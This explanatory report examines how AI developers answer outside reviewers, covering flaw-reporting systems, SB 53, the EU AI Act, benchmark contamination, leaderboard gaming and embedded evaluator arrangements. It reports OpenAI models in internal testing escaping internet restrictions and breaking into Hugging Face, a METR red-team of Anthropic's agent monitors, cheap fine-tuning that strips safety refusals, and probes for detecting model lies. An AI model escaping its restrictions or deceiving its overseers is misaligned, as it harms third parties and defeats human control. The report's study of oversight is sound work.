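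*Unmitigated?* (2026), a survey of what the world's largest companies disclose about AI risks, has the same limitation. Its researchers invited corrections from the 178 companies they had contact details for, but still think they probably underestimated what companies do because they relied on public documents. They suggest interviewing companies and collecting incident reports and enforcement actions, which would also help settle the question about the 154 findings.

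Other gaps in the evidence could make the companies look better than they should. Some of the 25 documented responses may not have fixed the fault, because an announced safeguard may not work. The study was also limited to published findings, and according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), companies have a large say in what evaluators release.

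Bovens's definition of accountability requires an actor to explain and justify its conduct, so an actor that stays silent about a fault does not meet it, even when the fault has gone. The lawyer could ask her 200 questions again and see that far fewer answers now omitted the deadline, but she would not know whether Tarn had fixed the fault deliberately or whether the next update might bring it back.

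Governments were not much more responsive. The Belfer Center study found evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19 per cent, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

Casper and his colleagues also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that AI companies might respond more consistently under similar formal arrangements for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. In the United States, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot order changes. When it makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, and the board publicly rates the responses it receives. An AI developer could likewise accept a duty to reply without giving reviewers control over its product.

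### What a reviewer risks

Anyone who tests a hosted model has to accept the provider's terms of service. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel write that these terms may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". They add that a broad reading of such terms can deter people from looking for flaws. Careful reviewers are especially likely to appear to break the terms, because someone who needs 2,995 answers to have a good chance of seeing a rare fault will use a program to collect them, which looks much more like automatic data collection than typing a few questions by hand.

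If a provider closes a reviewer's account, she can't repeat her test, answer criticism of it or check whether a fix has worked. People who run open-weight models on their own computers don't have this problem because they don't need an account.

In the open letter of March 2024, researchers asked companies to promise not to sue people for good-faith safety research (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). Under Longpre and Appel's 2025 proposal for the legal safe harbour, a provider would publish rules for testing and commit to taking no legal action unless it had evidence that a researcher had broken them. The provider could still write the rules narrowly, but researchers would at least know before they started what they were allowed to do.

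Bommasani and colleagues also recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators in their June 2025 report to California's governor. The state's legislature cited that report when it passed an AI safety law three months later. The law protects employees who report dangers but gives outside researchers no safe harbour.

### Where to send a report

A reviewer who is willing to risk reporting a fault may not know whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, cybersecurity bodies and public databases. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to had not heard of the available systems or did not know which one applied. Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports, which matters to people who hope to work for the companies they criticise.

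The forms also collect very different information. OpenAI's security bounty form has 7 fields, while the form from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has 53. Most have a field for the model but no standard field for its version, the website or app the reporter used, or the reporter's location. Developers told the researchers that they need these details to fix a fault. The tests of Grok in January 2026 showed that a model with the same name can behave differently on two websites on the same day.

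Three of the four developer forms in the comparison accept only security vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses an attacker could exploit. The lawyer's finding would not qualify, because Tarn's chatbot can leave out a deadline without anyone attacking it. Longpre and Appel want companies to extend the bounties they pay for security flaws to other harmful behaviour.

Many flaws also affect more than one company's models. A jailbreak that works on one chatbot often works on others, but companies rarely pass reports to their competitors. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations might spend a day or more filling in forms. Many people post jailbreaks on social media instead.

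Software security has long used coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately, a coordinating body alerts every affected company, and the details become public once the companies have had time to prepare a fix. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argued for a version that would also cover flaws unrelated to security. In 2025, 34 researchers developed the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposing a standard report, bounties for flaws, legal protection for researchers and a central office to pass each report to everyone affected. The standard report would include how often the bad output appears, so a developer could tell a fault in 30 per cent of answers from a single odd reply.

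FLARE-AI, which went online as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, is the first working part of this plan. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it, and then see only the relevant questions. The form has at most about 30 fields, six of them compulsory. Reporters get a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can read, and choose who should receive it. FLARE-AI keeps a copy only if the reporter sends the report, so there is no central store of unfixed flaws for an attacker to steal.

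FLARE-AI's designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but at launch it could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them. One of its connections is to the system that the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University uses for ordinary software flaws. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the centre's staff will review the reports they receive and, where justified, contact the affected companies. They can also give a flaw a public identification number. This would make a report harder to lose, because anyone could cite the number when asking a company what it had done about the flaw.

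There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, and Longpre and colleagues list both as questions for future research. It solves the useful problem of getting reports to the right recipients, but a company can still ignore the reports it receives.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, requires companies to disclose some information they used to share voluntarily. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

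| What SB 53 requires of large developers | What it leaves to them |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it | How much the framework promises |
| Publish a summary of risk assessments and their results with each new model | Whether to release the test questions, code and transcripts |
| Publish any important change to the framework within 30 days, with reasons | Whether to make the framework stricter or weaker |
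| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Whether to tell the public |
| Give people a way to contact the company | Whether to reply |

The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Companies may redact documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they generally have to explain each redaction and keep the full text for five years.

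The law does not cover most faults that outside reviewers find, such as a chatbot giving voters or tenants the wrong deadline. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" require that someone has already been harmed. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

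Members of the public can report a critical incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law requires the office to review reports from developers but only permits it to review those from the public. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary of anonymised and combined information, so customers won't know which company had the incidents.

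The National Law Review notes that penalties can reach $1 million per violation and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. A company's most enforceable promises are those in its own framework, so it has a reason to promise little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Vague phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it difficult to tell whether a company had kept its word. A framework that combined the best commitment from each company would have scored 54 per cent, so the scores were not low just because the standard was impossible.

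An early complaint under the law involved this sort of ambiguity. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Fortune, 2026). The group argued that if OpenAI found the rules unclear, it should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law required, at a minimum, adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but did not commit to investigating. Still, outsiders could make the complaint only because the framework was public and gave them a standard to apply.

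The European Union's AI Act requires more of developers. Those that make the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them, and it can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, but the Act's duties apply whether or not they sign. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, whereas California lets companies decide what to commit to in theirs.

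The Act provides two formal routes for complaints about these models. A company that builds products on a model can lodge a complaint against the developer, and an official panel of scientists can send the AI Office an alert. An independent reviewer can write to such a company, the panel or the AI Office, but none of them has to act on her letter. Neither California nor the EU requires a developer to answer the person who found a fault.

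### Embarrassment, customers, regulators and courts

Companies respond fastest to public embarrassment. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o four days after starting to release it, and xAI deleted a line from Grok's prompt on the day of the "MechaHitler" posts. Both faults were easy to see and mock. The findings in the Belfer study came from technical reports, which few people read, and this may be one reason so few of them led to a visible response. Embarrassment also encourages hasty fixes. xAI, for example, later blamed different instructions from the line it had first deleted.

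Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes the usual choice as a discreet email that disappears or a public shaming on social media. Shayne Longpre, who worked on the 2025 proposal and on FLARE-AI, says there that neither ensures a fix. He also recalls that software companies once didn't want to hear about security bugs either. It is encouraging that they changed their attitude, although a security bug is usually easier to define and repair than a model's tendency to give bad advice.

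Customers can put steadier pressure on a developer if they can withhold payment and switch to a competitor. A business that builds on a hosted model might make repairs a condition of its contract. But a fault often harms people who aren't the paying customers. Tarn's customers are landlords' associations, which lose nothing when a tenant misses a deadline. Someone who has to use a benefits office's chatbot can't switch to another one.

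Regulators can demand documents that no customer or volunteer could get. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that a group of states had asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics and that the company was cooperating. In July, OpenAI models bypassed restrictions on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states were demanding an explanation. The office said OpenAI had "released" the model responsible, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says the incident happened during internal testing. If the second account is right, no outside reviewer could have examined the model beforehand.

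The states were responding to a break-in with a named victim. A reviewer who warns of a harm that hasn't happened yet will probably find it harder to interest them. Regulators are also slow. The European Commission's investigation of Grok, which followed the image scandal of January 2026, was still undecided in early December.

Courts can award compensation, which none of the other routes guarantees. SB 53 gives individuals no right to sue, so a tenant who lost her case would have to rely on ordinary law, such as negligence or consumer protection. She would also have to show that the chatbot's answer caused her loss. The housing lawyer's published test could help her, because Tarn would struggle to claim afterwards that it hadn't known about the missing deadlines. For the same reason, Tarn's lawyers might advise it to fix the fault and never mention the report.

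People can also sue to find out the rules for releasing models. The US government had kept secret its framework for deciding which advanced models companies may release. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the campaign group Protect Democracy made a freedom of information request and sued, and that the government then handed over 132 pages. By his account, they reveal very little of the framework, so a reviewer still can't tell which findings would lead the government to hold back a model.

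## What publication costs and what restricted review offers instead

Companies and governments give several reasons for keeping models and tests private. Some are self-serving, but publication does have drawbacks, and they depend a lot on what a developer publishes. Publishing a system prompt reveals much less than publishing model weights.

### Test questions that leak into training data

Developers train language models on text from the web, so a public test may end up in the training data of later models. This contamination is often accidental. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench had got into GPT-4's training data, and left the benchmark out of the results it published at launch.

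A developer can search its training data for long runs of words from a test, but such a search misses paraphrases. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions that the usual word-matching search did not catch, and the model scored about as well as GPT-4.

Outsiders don't have the training data, so they look for indirect signs that a model was trained on a test. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of the questions. A model that wasn't trained on the test should assign about the same probability to the questions in a shuffled order as in the published one. If it assigns a clearly higher probability to the published order, its training data probably included the test file. This method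 misses contamination if the developer shuffled or paraphrased the questions before training.

Another method is to write new questions of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote roughly 1,200 problems to match a well-known public set. Some models scored as much as 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models did almost as well as on the public set. Contamination had inflated some scores but did not explain the best models' ability.

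Some organisers therefore keep their questions secret or replace them often. LiveBench, for example, regularly adds questions based on recent material. Secrecy is difficult with a hosted model, because the tester has to send the questions to the provider, which could save them. A tester can avoid this with an open-weight model by running it on her own machine.

A secret test is also only as trustworthy as the people who hold it. In January 2025, the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark and could see most of the problems, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about this arrangement.

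Secrecy also keeps outsiders from correcting errors like those they found in the public benchmarks. A reasonable compromise is to publish each batch of questions when a new batch replaces it.

### Rankings that companies can game

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public leaderboard where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that a few large companies could test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions this way before it launched Llama 4.

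Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If each of 27 scores has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average.

The big companies also received more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google got 19.2 per cent of it and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. Developers can learn from this data what voters ask and like. When the researchers trained a model on data that was 70 per cent from Arena, its win rate on a related automated test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

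LMArena replied that any developer may test unreleased models, and that a company isn't treating others unfairly by submitting more of them. It also pointed out that a published model keeps collecting new votes, so early luck should fade, and that the automated test differs from the Arena. These are fair points about luck and the size of the effect, but they don't address the complaint that the public never saw the discarded scores.

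When Meta launched Llama 4, it advertised a second-place ranking on LMArena for an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked about 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it tightened its own rules.

Publishing a ranking gives companies a reason to game it, but in both cases they could because part of the process was private. Singh and colleagues therefore asked LMArena to limit private versions and publish all their scores.

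### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer can switch off a hosted model if it discovers a danger, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded or rely on the safeguards built into them. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) that they had removed nearly all of the model's refusals for less than $200. The Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child abuse images online, warned in 2023 that offenders were producing such images with freely available AI image software.

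Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, reply that risk should be measured as marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, existing software or hosted models. They found that most studies of misuse had not measured this. Their point still applies to many releases, since a model no more capable than those already public adds little danger. It is less reassuring about a model that can do something no public model could do before, and the best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones.

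A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological weapons, and the resulting models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on it, but they could still use such information when someone put it in the prompt. Filtering out hacking material would probably be harder, because hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

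The risk of misuse is a serious reason not to release some weights, but a poor reason to withhold a system prompt or the records of most tests. A developer may still need to cut passages from a test about weapons.

### Trade secrets and scarce reviewers

Companies also worry that publication will help their rivals, and it can. Other teams were copying R1-Zero's training method within weeks of DeepSeek describing it. A competitor can even train an imitation on a hosted model's answers.

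A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). But companies also withhold much that falls outside this overlap. The code and prompts for rerunning a safety test reveal little about how to build a model, yet only one of the thirteen companies in the 2025 transparency index had released them.

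Publishing more material does not give reviewers more time or computing power, which are also scarce. Tech Policy Press argues that outside audits are limited because private companies control most of the data and computing the audits require. These shortages are a good reason to pay reviewers or give them free computing, but they don't justify secrecy, because reviewers inside a company also run short of time.

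### What reviewers see under restricted access

Developers can show reviewers material without publishing it. The main arrangements differ in what reviewers see and what they can tell others.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | What she may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Answers to her own questions | Usually everything, if the terms of service allow the test |
| Access to internals | Word probabilities, the model's internal activity and sometimes its weights | Whatever her contract allows |
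| Secure enclave | An agreed result, such as a score | The result and perhaps the test program |
| Embedded assessment | Selected internal models, records and staff | A report, after the developer has asked for cuts |

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor. The developer loads its encrypted model, the reviewer loads her encrypted questions, and both approve the program that will run the test. The processor decrypts the files only inside the enclave and releases only the result. The developer never learns the questions, so it can't train on them, and the reviewer never gets the weights. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the British government's AI institute. But a reviewer who gets only a score can't read a strange answer and decide what to ask next.

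Embedded assessments allow that kind of follow-up. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes the earliest one. In March 2026, a member of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. An outsider could not have done this work, because the monitoring systems are not part of any product.

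Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, makes the general case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers have usually received a model's final version shortly before release. By then, the company may have been using earlier versions for months. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were still in internal testing.

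The inquiry into that break-in also showed how limited inside access can be. Three researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

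### How much access an audit needs

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how far each of these three resources can replace another. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how much of the audited model each probe could see, how many queries it received and how large it was.

One task was to find out whether a model treats two groups differently. The researchers defined the gap as

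gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2|

and measured how far the probe's estimate was from the true figure. With reasonably large probes, going from 4 to 100 queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap is a fact about the model's outputs and more outputs give a better average.

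The result was very different when the developer cheated by reporting the model's answer to another input. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random false report as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe given only the final answers scored about 0.5, however many it was given. On average, adding the number behind each answer raised the score by 0.08, adding the model's last internal layer raised it by another 0.06, and adding the first internal layer raised it by a further 0.05.

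The third task used probes to detect lies by four open-weight language models. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's internals, the probes scored 0.90 on average. With access to one internal layer, they averaged 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Access to more layers added almost nothing. However, these probes were trained on models that were told to lie, and the average score of the probes with the most transcripts and layers fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds of lie. Extra transcripts often made this problem slightly worse.

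The first two tasks used tiny artificial models, so the exact numbers are unlikely to apply to a commercial chatbot. The general pattern is plausible. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data found a hidden goal that a team that could only query the model missed.

The housing lawyer who wants to know how often Tarn's chatbot leaves out a deadline would find more queries more useful than access to the weights. A company could give reviewers like her thousands of free queries even if it refuses to reveal its internals. But if she suspects that Tarn is tampering with the answers it gives to testers, she needs to see more of the system.

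### The pledges of September 2026

In September, after details of the Hugging Face break-in alarmed the field, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed support for the idea.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of evaluation organisations. The signatories asked for independent evaluators from several organisations, openness about their methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and the same access as a company's own senior risk staff. Under the letter's terms, companies could remove sensitive details from a report, but only for a limited time and for specific reasons such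 as privacy or security.

A company can also withdraw its cooperation, as Anthropic did the same month. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that the company had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute. Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company.

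### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over publication. Its two sources, who knew about the talks, said the companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and stopping anyone from working inside two companies at once.

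*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by firms still getting to know its models. OpenAI said that it did not want to control entire reports, that it usually cut confidential details, and that evaluators could tell readers when the cuts were large.

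A right of approval is much stronger than a right to remove secrets, because it lets a company stop a report just for having an embarrassing conclusion. A company that can only remove secrets can still take out the evidence for such a conclusion, but readers at least learn what the evaluators concluded. Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, under which companies already let evaluators publish confidential details without consent, so looser terms are possible for at least some work.

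### OpenAI's first agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training.

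Apollo and Transluce have disclosed much about their terms, which the table compares with the letter's conditions. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Apollo's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| What the open letter asks for | What OpenAI agreed to |
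|---|---|
| Access equal to that of senior risk staff | A selection of models, tests and records for Transluce, with OpenAI deciding on further requests |
| Candid talks with relevant staff | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with an employee who is not pre-approved |
| Editorial control, with limited cuts | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask for cuts of any non-public information |
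| Publication of findings and evidence | Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Direct contact with the board | Transluce can go to the board's safety committee, which also gets the uncut findings |
| No payment that depends on the findings | Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI covers the computing |

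OpenAI says it is giving evaluators deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. It told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. It also said it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because staff can tell evaluators what they are missing. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training".

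Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the partners are credible. He also concludes that the agreements break Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. The evaluators are allowed to describe their restrictions, so readers can judge how much weight a favourable report deserves. Transluce has promised to list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

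### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator with full access could still be too close to the company. Anthropic chose Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to a headline linked from Stan's report, Anthropic is paying the firm and admits that this is not how it should work.

Non-profit evaluators avoid direct payment but still depend on companies in other ways. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. An evaluator that will need that access again has a reason to soften its criticism.

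Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if investors in oil companies funded the inspectors of those companies. His follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), criticises AEF-1, the standard that the AI Evaluator Forum publishes for its members' work. AEF-1 covers whether evaluators currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left the company or hope to join it. The science journal PNAS, by comparison, asks its authors about the previous 48 months.

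One of Mowshowitz's examples is a METR assessment of Anthropic. An evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, but the "No" in the report to the question about current employment was correct. Another example is Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work.

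These connections don't show that anyone has softened a finding. The field is small, and many people who know how to test an advanced model learned it at an AI company. But Bak-Coleman's proposed questions about recent jobs and pending offers would take little effort to answer. They matter more for embedded assessments than for open evaluation, because the public cannot repeat an embedded evaluator's work if it doubts the evaluator's motives.

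### Open review compared with inside review

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that transparency alone can't justify trust in the most advanced systems, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Other industries deal with this by having auditors examine private records and publish their conclusions. The authors propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, at which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible.

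Until then, inside reviewers may be misled, and few people can catch their mistakes. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the six-day inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, but sceptics can repeat CAISI's public tests of DeepSeek.

Open reviewers see less of a model than invited reviewers do, but they don't need the developer's permission. In its list of past assessments, METR labels its work on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as partnerships and its reports on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen, all of which have open weights, as "No company involvement". Nobody can recall released weights, which is dangerous when criminals have them, but it also means that a developer can't punish a critical reviewer by taking the model away.

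The two kinds of review also tend to find different faults. OpenAI's first assessments focus on training, safeguards and internal use, and at most a few dozen specialists will do them. The specialists might discover that a model evades its monitors, but they are unlikely to notice that it gives tenants the wrong deadline, which a housing lawyer could find with an ordinary account.

### Mixed forms of publication

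Some arrangements combine inside access with publication. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, the companies approved which private details it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report covering all of them. Reporting on several companies together makes it easier for each to take part but may make it harder to tell which company has a problem.

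Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a version with cuts. This lets people with authority over the company see the evidence, although a board also has an interest in the company's reputation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter, with a note wherever a cut affects the conclusions. The company would then publish which recommendations it accepts and report on its progress. These public responses would help address the silence that the Belfer study found after most adverse findings.

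Delaying publication works for information that becomes less sensitive with time. A company could hold back the details of a security flaw until it has fixed the flaw, or put an old model in escrow for later release. It should set the date or condition in advance, because otherwise it can keep finding reasons to wait.

Evaluators can also give outsiders part of the work to check. Transluce may publish results only about released models, which keeps its findings about internal models private. But if it also publishes its questions and marking rules, anyone with an account can ask the released models the same questions. If outsiders get similar results, they will have some reason to trust Transluce's work on the models they cannot access.
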